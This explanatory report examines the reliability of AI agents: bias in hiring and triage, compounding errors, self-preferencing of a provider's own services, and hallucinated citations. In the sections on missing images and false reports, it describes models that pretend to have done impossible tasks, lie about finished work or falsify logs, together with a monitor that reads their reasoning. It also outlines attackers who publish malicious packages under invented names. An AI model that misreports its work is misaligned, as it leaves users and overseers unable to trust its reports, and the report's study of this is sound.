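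### Do newer models pass?

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency triage. The models rated single applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant gap after a correction for the number of tests. The shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance. An applicant's place in the list affected the rankings at least as much as any name did.

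The models may have behaved well partly because the test was easy to recognize. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked them what a side-by-side comparison of identical applications was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The researchers therefore also used disguised rankings, in which the applications differed in quality. The models volunteered that explanation for only 2% of these, and the rankings still showed no clear racial gap. For hiring, the test was sensitive enough to rule out a disadvantage as large as one reported in earlier research on charitable aid, but it was not sensitive enough for lending or triage.

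Real employers give a model much more information than most tests do. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first used simple prompts that told models not to discriminate, and found almost no gaps in interview rates by race or gender. They then added a company's name, location and culture description from public careers pages. With Meta's details added, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Every gap that the added details caused favoured Black or female applicants, and removing phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

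The gaps in the three commercial models disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. On 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the race or gender signal changed, yet its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Someone reading an agent's trajectory could therefore find a sensible reason for each rejection and still miss the bias.

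Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models, but with short, standard prompts. Their result is encouraging, but it does not show that these models would treat applicants equally in an employer's actual system. The clinic should test its agent with its own job description and policy in the prompt.

Hiring agents also search for candidates and choose which profiles to open, which these tests leave out. Evidence on complete agents is scarce. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) studies résumé screening by two agents but does not compare demographic groups. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an audit of a public employment system in which equal overall results for men and women could hide gaps by age and salary level. Vohra and Ravikiran still detected no racial gap when models submitted decisions through a tool, as an agent does.

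### Medical advice for identical symptoms

In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) gave nine models 500 invented emergency cases, each in 24 versions. One version contained only the medical details, and the other 23 added a label such as a race, an income level or a sexual orientation. The models decided how urgent each case was, which tests the patient needed, whether to admit them, and whether they needed a mental health assessment.

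The largest differences were in mental health. GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend an assessment for homeless patients than for patients without a label, and 40.6% more likely for transgender men. Some differences were in the opposite direction. For example, Phi-3.5-mini's score for recommending an assessment was 8.2% lower for Arab patients. Urgency ratings changed much less, with significant differences in only two of the nine models, and by 3% at most.

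The final study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, covered 1,000 cases, 32 patient descriptions and more than 1.7 million answers. According to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, the models were far more likely to recommend advanced scans for high-income patients, and the differences did not match what doctors would recommend. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for other groups. That figure is probably relative to what doctors considered necessary rather than to other groups, since the increases over unlabelled patients in the earlier version were far smaller.

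Unlike a name on a job application, a label such as "homeless" can be medically relevant. A doctor may reasonably admit a patient who has nowhere to recover, so a higher admission rate for homeless patients is not necessarily unfair. Ordering more scans for richer patients with the same symptoms is harder to justify.

The models in these studies are now old, and results for one model are weak evidence about another. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested less pain medication for women and more transfers for uninsured patients. The size and kind of bias varied with the model and the task.

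### Which remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be fair. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues tested this in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), using five models and 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format. Without the instruction, female names scored 0.162 points higher than male names on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to ignore name and gender reduced the gap to 0.137 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 percentage points despite similar instructions. Prompting helped more in medicine, where it reduced GPT-4o's bias in 67% of cases, according to UCSF. Asking the model for an explanation is not a reliable alternative. In the Singapore study, it slightly widened the gaps between groups on average and had mixed effects on individual models.

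Removing names works better, at least when nothing else reveals the person's group. In the Japanese study, it cut the advantage for women from 0.139 to about 0.004 points. This was inevitable, because the male and female versions differed only in the name. However, GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the applications when a placeholder replaced the name.

Real résumés contain clues other than names. The models in the Singapore study scored 0.925 to 0.997 at identifying ethnicity without names, where 1 is perfect. Languages were the main clue. When Tan and colleagues removed hobbies, volunteering and activities, Gemini 3 Flash's score stayed at about 0.97 or higher, but it fell to 0.130 once they removed languages too. The 32 volunteers who read the résumés could also identify ethnicity and gender almost perfectly once they had seen all the clues, so hiding only the name would not hide them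 from human readers either. The clinic could delete hobbies with little loss, but deleting languages would be a mistake if many of its patients speak Tamil and the receptionist has to talk to them.

Karvonen and Marks tried changing the model's internal calculations instead. A model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. They compared the average activations for texts associated with White and Black people, and used the difference to define a direction, **u**, with length 1. The product ⟨**v**, **u**⟩ shows how far an activation **v** lies along that direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the averages for the two groups. The edit replaces **v** with

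**v**′ = **v** − (⟨**v**, **u**⟩ − *b*)**u**

If the average is 3 for one group and 1 for the other, *b* is 2. After the edit, every activation has the value 2 along **u**, whichever group the text suggests, and is otherwise unchanged. They made a similar edit for gender.

In four open models, the edits reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every setting tested. They also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse College, where most students are Black. On a broad test of knowledge, the edits lowered the score of Mistral Small 24B by 0.1 points and that of Gemma-3 12B by 3.7. This is the strongest result among the remedies covered here, but the method requires access to the model's internals, so a clinic that rents a closed model can't use it.

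Rebalancing the training data should help most with thin coverage, but there is little direct evidence. N-ATLaS is a model with 8 billion weights that developers trained further on about 200,000 examples in each of Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. In tests by Afolabi and colleagues, it answered 15% of the Nigerian questions correctly in English, 12% in Hausa and 6% in Igbo. The effect of the extra training is unknown because the study did not compare N-ATLaS with the model it was built from, and it is also far smaller than the leading models. Still, the result suggests that examples in a language do not automatically supply facts about the country where people speak it. The study did not test the more direct remedy of adding the statistical tables to the training data.

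### When equal treatment has two meanings

Employers can also correct a shortlist after the model ranks the candidates. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes a LinkedIn method that reorders search results so that groups appear in chosen proportions. Whether this is fairer depends on the measure of fairness, because equal approval rates and equal error rates can conflict.

Suppose 100 people from each of two towns apply for nursing jobs. Northtown has a nursing school, and 60 of its applicants hold the required licence, compared with 30 of Southtown's. An agent that approves exactly the applicants who hold a licence makes no errors in either group, but it approves 60% of applicants from Northtown and 30% from Southtown.

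To approve 45 people from each town, the agent would have to reject 15 of Northtown's licensed applicants (25%) and approve 15 of Southtown's unlicensed applicants (21%). It would reject no licensed applicants from Southtown and approve no unlicensed applicants from Northtown.

The conflict remains if the agent makes mistakes. Let *q* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified applicants whom the agent approves, and *f* the share of unqualified applicants whom it approves. The group's approval rate is *qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, their approval rates differ by

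(*q*₁ − *q*₂)(*t* − *f*)

This is zero only if both groups have the same share of qualified applicants, or if *t* equals *f*. If *t* equals *f*, the agent approves unqualified people as often as qualified ones, so it is useless for screening.

A matched-pair test, in which only the town differs, does not settle which measure to use. The agent that checks licences passes because a licensed nurse gets the same answer with either address, while the agent that approves 45 people from each town fails. An employer who wants equal approval rates here has to accept that some people with the same qualifications will get different answers.

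Equal error rates also have a weakness, because measuring them requires knowing who was actually qualified. A nurse's licence is easy to verify, but for a receptionist's job the only record may be past managers' ratings. If those managers underrated some group, an agent that matches their ratings equally well for everyone will repeat the unfairness. For nurses, the clinic should require the licence and try to attract more licensed applicants from Southtown, for instance by paying for training there.

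## What happens when errors are carried through many steps?

An agent can base further decisions on a mistake before anyone has a chance to check it. If a chatbot gives the clinic's receptionist a wrong delivery time, she can check it before ordering. An agent that recalls the same wrong time may rule out a supplier, compare only the remaining offers and order from one of the others. The receptionist then sees an order for the right gloves at a reasonable price, with no sign that the agent ruled out a cheaper supplier by mistake.

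### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent gets each step of a 20-step task right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at another, the probability that the agent gets all 20 steps right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about one task in three contains at least one error.

Now suppose that the agent, or the program around it, catches and repairs half of the errors before they do any damage. The chance of a lasting error at each step falls to 1%, and the probability of a clean task rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. In general, if *e* is the error rate per step, *c* the share of errors caught and repaired, and *n* the number of steps, the probability of finishing without a lasting error is

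P = (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

With 98% reliability per step, the formula gives these results:

| Steps | No errors repaired | Half repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 20 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% | 90% |
| 100 | 13% | 37% | 82% |

An agent that doesn't repair its errors needs to get 99.5% of its steps right to finish a 20-step task with no errors left 90% of the time. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right can reach the same result by repairing about three-quarters of its errors.

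### Why steps are not independent

The clinic's real success rate could be well above or below 67%, even if the agent gets exactly 98% of its steps right. In 100 orders of 20 steps each, 40 of the 2,000 steps would go wrong. If the errors are independent, about 67 orders would have none.

But suppose the only difficult step is the glove size, which the stock list leaves out, and the agent gets it wrong in 40 of the 100 orders. Each error then spoils a different order, and 60 are clean. Or suppose the agent logs in to the wrong clinic's account at the start of two orders, so that everything it does in them is wrong. Those two orders contain all 40 errors, and the other 98 are clean.

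Errors caused by earlier errors therefore make failed orders worse without reducing the number of clean orders, since they occur only after something has already gone wrong. The clinic can fix a wrong glove size with a phone call and an exchange, but an order on someone else's account may take days to sort out. In tests of single steps, each step usually starts from correct information, so a score of 98% does not show how well the agent will do once it is working from wrong information.

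The chance that an agent repairs an error also depends on the error. An agent that wrote "medium" because it is a likely glove size will probably find "medium" plausible when it rereads the form. It is more likely to repair errors that produce a visible reaction, such as a missing postcode that makes the form return an error message. An agent that repairs half of its errors may therefore be repairing the ones that are easiest to notice, while the rest stay in the finished order.

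### How reliable are single answers?

Google DeepMind tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), which gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 80.5–92.4% of the families when they had to answer every version correctly on every run. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

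The five models scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they could solve these problems, but not consistently.

Their errors also clustered. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get eight answers in a row right only 78% of the time. Even asking each question in a family only twice takes eight answers, yet the five models passed an average of 85.8% of the families. They handled most families reliably and made repeated errors on a few, as with the two bad orders on the wrong account.

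These scores are probably lower than the models would get on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. They also gave the models no tools, so that the results would reflect the model alone. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. An agent may therefore make more mistakes reading an order form from a screenshot than from text, and more web pages about suppliers would not help it read the screenshot.

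### Finding the step that went wrong

An error has to be found before it can be repaired, and *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find errors. The dataset contains 693 trajectories from seven agent programs, averaging 7.6 steps. In 443 of them, the agent reached a plausible but wrong answer. In one example, a question involved three regions called X, Y and Z, and the agent matched the letters with the wrong regions in its first step. It then passed these matches to a Python program, which ran as instructed and returned a wrong result.

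The step responsible for a failure is the earliest one whose correction would have made the final answer right. If the clinic's agent misreads the stock list in step 2 and therefore orders too few boxes in step 6, step 2 is responsible. This definition does not fit a run with two unrelated errors that each spoil the answer, because correcting only one would leave the answer wrong.

Liu and colleagues distinguish five kinds of error. The table gives an example of each for the clinic's agent, the number of trajectories with that kind of error, and how often, on average, five commercial models found the responsible step.

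| Kind of error | Example | Trajectories | Step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The agent sets out to order masks as well as gloves | 67 | 26.9% |
| Retrieval | It summarises "three days" on a supplier's page as "next day" | 82 | 34.6% |
| Reasoning | It multiplies the price per box by 4 instead of 40 | 118 | 54.9% |
| Human interaction | It asks for the budget, and a member of staff gives the wrong figure | 73 | 47.9% |
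| Tool use | It submits the form with the wrong product code | 103 | 11.6% |

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the responsible step in 41.1% of the wrong trajectories overall. For errors in tool use, the five models did little better than picking a step at random, which would succeed 7.2% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that the state of the environment is hard to track while an agent acts on it. Some of these errors are also steps the agent left out. If it should have checked the stock level and never did, the trajectory contains no false sentence about it.

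The models were not much better at noticing that something had gone wrong at all. GPT-5 correctly judged 70.6% of the 693 trajectories as right or wrong. Since 443 of them were wrong, always answering "wrong" would have scored 63.9%.

Liu and colleagues deliberately made the test hard. They first had four models judge each trajectory, and dropped every case in which all four agreed on both the verdict and the step. They also removed runs that had visibly failed, for example because the agent ran out of turns. The scores would be higher on an ordinary mix of cases, and the share of wrong trajectories does not estimate how often agents fail. The four judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the 13 models tested, so the selection removed cases that they would have got right. Human annotators found the task difficult too, agreeing on the responsible step 77.9% of the time before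 they discussed their differences.

The responsible step was harder to find in longer trajectories. GPT-5 found it in 40.3% of trajectories with up to five steps and in 23.9% of those with 11 or more. Part of that drop is unavoidable because longer trajectories have more steps to choose from. Showing GPT-5 one step at a time and asking after each whether an error had occurred raised its overall accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%, but used about 3.4 times as many tokens, the units in which models process text. The agents mostly ran on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and all the models used as judges now have successors, so current models may do better.

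### Early choices that later work copies

A skewed preference can spread through a task much as a false fact does. Coding agents favour certain languages and libraries, and they may also favour services sold by the company that made the model. Catal, Wolf and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) with 20 programming scenarios, such as storing files in the cloud or turning speech into text. In each scenario, several providers offer comparable services and the prompt doesn't specify which to use.

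The researchers tested ten models with ties to a provider. Some ties are indirect, such as the one between OpenAI's models and Microsoft's cloud services. Three other models, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, had no known ties to any of the providers and served as controls. A model might pick a provider simply because that provider is popular, so the researchers measured how often each tied model used its own provider's services and subtracted how often the controls used them for the same tasks. If a Google model uses Google's services 60% of the time and the controls use them 40% of the time, the excess is 20 percentage points.

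When the models wrote one piece of code per prompt, six of the ten used their own provider's services more often than the controls, by a statistically significant margin. Seven of the ten also worked as agents and built projects of ten files each. As agents, all seven favoured their own provider, and for six the excess was significantly larger than in single answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro used Google's services less often than the controls in single answers, but used them 16.3 points more often as an agent.

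Three models also wrote all ten files in a single reply, without tools. This separates the effect of working as an agent from that of knowing the whole project in advance. The last two columns of the table show how often these models used their own provider's services in each case.

| Model | Excess in single answers | Excess as an agent | Own services, ten files in one reply | Own services, ten files as an agent |
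|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 18.8 points | 39.2 points | 43.2% | 79.0% |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 12.2 points | 30.8 points | 23.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) | 7.9 points | 18.2 points | 37.9% | 43.5% |

Most of the preference in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Nova Pro appeared only when they worked as agents, but working as an agent made little difference for GPT-5.4 Mini.

Four of the ten files were unrelated to the service chosen in the first. In one project, the first file sends messages between programs, and the four unrelated files summarise text, check it for unsafe content, translate it and store documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file 75.6% of the time. When it did, Google's share of the unrelated files was 90.3%. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus used an Alibaba service in the first file only 4.5% of the time, but when it did, Alibaba's share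 of the unrelated files was 77.8%.

A human programmer might also stay with one provider, because that means one account and one bill. To test this explanation, Catal and colleagues compared the tied models with controls that had picked the same provider for the first file of the same project. Four of the five tied models they could compare this way stayed with their own provider 30.2 to 46.5 points more often than the controls did. For the fifth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference was only 2.4 points and could be chance. A general tendency towards consistency therefore doesn't fully explain the result.

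The models might also have planned the whole project around one provider from the start. The researchers tested this by giving three models one file at a time and hiding the later tasks while the models wrote the first file. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept its first choice 75.5% of the time, down from 94.6%, so planning explains part of its persistence. All three models still kept their first choice at least 66.2% of the time.

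When the researchers chose the provider for the first file themselves, the later files mostly used the same one, and did so more often when it was the model's own provider. A software team can make use of this by naming its provider at the start.

These results do not show that pretraining data cause the preference. Gemini 2.5 Flash's excess doubled when it worked as an agent instead of writing one answer, although its weights were the same. Working as an agent must therefore contribute, though it may only strengthen a tendency learned in training. If that tendency came only from the public web, the controls would probably share much of it, and the subtraction would remove that part. What remains could come from documents that only the provider has, used in pretraining or post-training, or from rewards for code that runs on the provider's own systems. Catal and colleagues measured choices,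 not the reasons for them. Finding the stage responsible would require testing copies of a model saved before and after each stage of training, as Parikh did for brands.

### Packages and images that do not exist

Agents also invent details that cause harm only if the agents act on them. A coding agent may write a command to install a software package that has a plausible name but does not exist. The name comes from the same kind of guess as the invented titles for Kalai's dissertation. Usually the installation fails, and the agent reads the error message and tries something else. But an attacker can ask popular models for code, note which package names they invent, and publish harmful software under those names. The installation then succeeds, so the agent gets no error message to show that the name was wrong. A company can prevent this by letting its agents install packages only from an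 approved list.

Models may also answer questions about a file or image they never received. In 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5 and its predecessor, o3, for this. It removed the images from questions about them, disabled the web browsing tool in tasks that needed it, and set programming tasks that could not be completed, for example because the agent had no network access. OpenAI counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, a definition that does not require a motive.

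| Test | o3 | GPT-5 with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
| Impossible programming tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Flagged responses in ordinary use | about 4.8% | about 2.1% |

The figures for ordinary use come from an automatic monitor that reads the model's reasoning. On a set of test conversations, 81% of its alarms were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases.

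OpenAI writes that models may learn such behaviour from deceptive text in pretraining or from rewards in post-training. To reduce it, OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. The large improvement over o3 suggests that rewards matter a great deal here, though other differences between the two models may also have contributed. The tests also resembled the training tasks, so GPT-5 may do less well when something is missing in a way that OpenAI did not train for.

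Later models did not improve steadily. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 1.6% of responses in ordinary use, but at first it seemed more willing than earlier models to answer questions about missing images. This was partly because some prompts demanded a strict format, such as "Only output an integer", and following it left the model no room to mention that there was no image.

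The clinic's order form works in the same way if it requires a glove size and has no "unknown" option. An agent that has learned to complete forms will enter a size even when it doesn't know the right one. Adding an "unknown" option, or a rule to stop and ask, would help more than extra training text about gloves. Models also differ in how readily they ask. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asked for much less additional information than GPT-5.2 in a test with health questions, and lists this as a weakness where information may be missing.

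### False reports of finished work

A false final report can hide every earlier error. If an agent fails to submit the clinic's order for gloves but reports that they are on their way, the clinic is left without gloves and doesn't know it needs to reorder.

How often this happens depends on the task and the instructions. GPT-5 gave a deceptive response to 17% of the impossible programming tasks, while Zhang found severe cases in around 2% of real coding sessions, most of which were presumably possible to complete. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a test of whether the model would falsify a log. With the same weights, GPT-5 behaved deceptively in 3.4% of cases when the prompt simply gave it a goal, and in 21% when the prompt added wording such as "nothing else matters". A clinic that tells its agent to get the gloves by Friday at all costs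 may therefore be making a false report more likely.

Newer models can still make false reports. In one outside test, GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, according to *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay written by the model Claude. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a later model, cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

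The consulting firm Deloitte used a language model in preparing a report for the Australian government, and the published version cited works that do not exist. Hetzscholdt reports that Deloitte repaid 97,587 Australian dollars, the final instalment of the 440,000-dollar contract. People took the text from draft to publication and could have checked the references at each stage. An agent that searches, writes and publishes on its own can go through the same stages in minutes, possibly with no check at any of them.

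Deloitte could correct its report, but some actions are harder to reverse. An agent that tidies a shared folder may delete a colleague's changes along with its own. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to undo its own changes after long tasks while leaving the user's work alone, and reports that the model did this much better than earlier models. This helps with files, where the old version can often be restored, but if the clinic's agent has ordered the wrong gloves, it can cancel the order only if the supplier agrees.

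## Does looking things up solve the problem?

The clinic could prevent many wrong orders by having its agent read a supplier's website before ordering, instead of relying on what the model recalls. This is called retrieval, which means fetching documents or records during a task and adding them to the prompt. Retrieval works very well for short facts that many websites state. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. That is close to the maximum, because an estimated 3% of the test's own answers are wrong. Longer answers on obscure subjects are much harder to get right. On a difficult test that the paper introduces, the best combination of model and web search in early 2026 still hallucinated about 30% of the time.

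### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose the agent needs to find out whether a family wholesaler can deliver nitrile gloves by Friday. The model first writes a search query. If the query names a national chain, the wholesaler's page may not come up at all. Similarly, in the study by Monaco and colleagues, GPT-5.5's first queries often named well-known travel brands.

The search tool then returns a list of results, usually titles, web addresses and short extracts. The delivery page may be missing because the search engine never indexed it. The agent chooses a few results to open, and it may choose a page for the website it is on rather than for its content. If the wholesaler keeps its terms in a PDF, the tool may fail to open it.

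The agent may confuse the delivery time for gloves with the one for masks on the same page, or overlook a minimum order further down. It can also read the page correctly and still be wrong because the page is out of date. Models often don't notice such errors, and in tests by Yang and colleagues they usually accepted search results that were plausible but wrong.

Finally, the agent writes its answer and adds a link. It may write that delivery is free because many supplier pages in the training data mention free delivery, even though the linked page does not. The link leads to the right page, so only someone who reads that page will notice the unsupported claim.

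If the search finds nothing, training influences whether the agent admits this or guesses. The *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, the website for Fan and colleagues' HalluHard test, describes a "dangerous middle zone" of obscure but real subjects. Models often decline to answer questions about invented things, but they tend to fill in plausible details about real things that appear only a few times in their training data. A wholesaler with five web pages is probably in that zone.

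### Which gaps can retrieval fill?

Retrieval can supply facts from after the knowledge cutoff, such as this week's delivery times. It can also supply rare facts. A fact may have to appear many times in the training data before a model can recall it, but an agent that looks it up needs to find only one page that contains it. Private facts, such as the clinic's stock level, were never in the training data and can only come from the clinic's own records.

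Thin coverage can still limit an agent that searches, because a subject that few people have written about has few pages to find, and a search engine may rank them low. Retrieval also doesn't settle questions that are not about facts. For example, an agent that reads two suppliers' pages and finds their offers equal must still choose between them.

### Testing answers with citations

Fan and colleagues used 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. For law, they reused 200 questions that Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) had put to commercial legal research tools in *Hallucination-Free?*. One question is whether a court should admit testimony that a man accused of assault had said, the night before, that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half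 from papers with more than 1,000.

After each of the first two answers, another model wrote a follow-up question, so every conversation had three rounds. The models had to cite sources for their factual claims. An automatic checker then looked up each source and read the full text where it could. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist as described or did not support the claim.

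To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three subjects with citations and checked up to five claims per answer. For coding, they used all 200 questions and counted an answer as a hallucination if it installed, imported or called anything that does not exist. They tested two of the strongest models both with and without web search:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with thinking | GPT-5.2 with thinking and search |
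|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped most with research and medicine, where the models did worst without it. It did not help GPT-5.2 with law or Claude Opus 4.5 with coding. Both rates were slightly higher with search, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

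Some of the claims counted in a rate of 30% may be true but cite a page that does not contain them, so the rate is not the share of claims that were false. Such citations are still a serious fault for a reader who relies on them. Both models now have successors, which would probably score better, because in this test newer models made fewer errors than older ones from the same developer.

In the table, GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Opus 4.5 without search but worse with it. A clinic that used the test without search to choose between them would have picked the worse model for an agent that searches, as most agents now can. Tests without search are still useful because they can measure the knowledge an agent uses to write queries and judge results. They also show how the agent may do on the many small facts it never looks up.

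### Real sources that don't support the claim

A citation can fail because the source does not exist or because a real source does not support the claim. Web search mostly fixes the first problem. With search, the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a missing or wrongly described source fell from 38.6% to 7.0% on the research questions, and GPT-5.2's fell from 28.1% to 6.4%.

Unsupported claims were more persistent. With search, the sources did not support 29.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. About 76% of Claude's remaining hallucinations and 88% of GPT-5.2's cited a real source correctly, based on subtracting the claims with bad references from all hallucinated claims.

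In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model claimed that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, but according to that paper, the answers should not change over time. Someone who only checked that the paper exists would have accepted the claim.

Fan and colleagues suggest that this kind of error is common because paper titles appear on many websites, while the details are often only in the full text. The models learned little about those details in training, and their search tools could not open PDFs directly from the links they found. Claude's lower rate is probably due in part to its sources, since it cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Encyclopedias are easier to read, so the gap may not mean that Claude read more carefully.

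In the subjects with citations, the models hallucinated more as the conversation went on, partly because each new answer built on the earlier ones. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answers reappeared later. In coding, the models hallucinated less from round to round, perhaps because the follow-up questions were narrower, such as a request to fix one function.

### Which websites do agents favour?

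An agent that searches for a hotel may find similar rooms on Booking.com and Expedia. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied whether the website itself influences the agent's choice. They gave 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or scholarly papers to 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models wrote their own search queries, received up to ten results at a time and selected the ones that suited the request.

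A website's items may be chosen because they are better or higher on the list. To control for quality, Song and colleagues had another model judge which of the user's requirements each item met, with all website names removed, and then compared items that met exactly the same requirements. To control for position, they showed every list in all its rotations, so that each item appeared once in each position, and compared two items only when they were in the same position.

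From these comparisons they estimated a rating β for each website, with the average website at 0. The model they used is an extension of the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rank players from the results of their matches. When items from websites *s* and *r* are compared, the three possible outcomes have these weights:

- exp(β_s) if the agent selects only the item from *s*
- exp(β_r) if it selects only the item from *r*
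- ν·exp((β_s + β_r)/2) if it selects both or neither

The probability of an outcome is its weight divided by the sum of all three, and ν controls how common ties are. The preference score τ is the expected difference in selection rates between a website and the average one:

τ = (exp(β) − 1) / (exp(β) + 1 + ν·exp(β/2))

For example, if ν is 2, a website with a rating of 0.6 has a score of 0.822/5.522, or about 0.15. The agent would select its items 15 percentage points more often than equally suitable items from an average website.

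For the four most common websites in each of the three areas, 110 of the 144 combinations of model and website showed a clear preference for or against the website. The median score was +15 points for favoured websites and −18 for disfavoured ones. The models largely agreed. All 12 favoured Walmart, ten favoured Booking.com and half avoided Expedia.

Agents often chose a worse item because of this. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one of them. Agents typically selected the worse item 68% of the time when it was on a favoured website and the better one was on a disfavoured website. The figure was 19% when both websites were neutral, and 2% when the better item was on the favoured website.

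### Swapping the website names

These comparisons do not show whether the agents reacted to the website or to something else about its items, such as more detailed descriptions. Song and colleagues therefore took pairs of equally suitable items, one from a favoured website and one from a disfavoured website, and swapped the website names and addresses while keeping the titles and descriptions the same. They showed the agents each pair with the original and the swapped websites, in both orders. An agent that ignored the website would choose the two websites equally often.

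The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, four of the models chose an item when it carried the favoured website's name:

| Model | Shopping | Accommodation | Scholarly papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 38.5 | 13.3 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.5 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 14.9 | 21.4 |

A difference of 27 points means that GPT-5.6 Luna chose the product with the favoured name about 63.5% of the time and the other product about 36.5%. The effect was positive for all 12 models in all three areas, although a few of the accommodation results, including Gemini's, could be due to chance.

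An item's source, like a well-known brand, can be reasonable to consider. Song and colleagues found that websites whose items met the requirements well tended to have higher preference scores. But the source is a poor reason to choose a worse item when the agent has both descriptions in its prompt.

Training can create this kind of preference even if it only rewards good choices. Song and colleagues labelled 5,000 pairs of products with invented shop names and trained three small models on them, always rewarding the choice of the better product. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the pairs, the models later chose that shop 70–75% of the time when two products were equally good. When it had the better product in half of the pairs, they chose it about 50% of the time. This shows that a model can learn to use a shop's name as a shortcut, but it does not prove that commercial models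 acquired their preferences in the same way.

### Reducing the preference for certain websites

Balanced training reduced an existing preference for Amazon in the same three models. Before this training, they chose Amazon over equally good offers from eBay, Etsy or AliExpress 54–63% of the time. After training on pairs in which Amazon had the better product half the time, they chose it 50–52% of the time.

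A clinic can't retrain a closed model, but it can change what the agent sees. Hiding website names and addresses weakened the preference for certain websites but didn't remove it. When Song and colleagues showed the names and addresses again, favoured websites' scores rose by an average of 5.8 points and disfavoured websites' scores fell by 5.9. Most of this change came from the web address alone, so deleting a shop's name from the text but leaving the link would achieve little.

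Missing information strengthens the preference. When a product page gave no price, some agents reasoned that the favoured shop usually had low prices. Adding the same suitable price to both products reduced the favoured shop's share for all five models in this experiment, by 2.8 to 28.3 percentage points. Telling the models that the web address was unrelated to the price changed their choices by at most 1.3 points.

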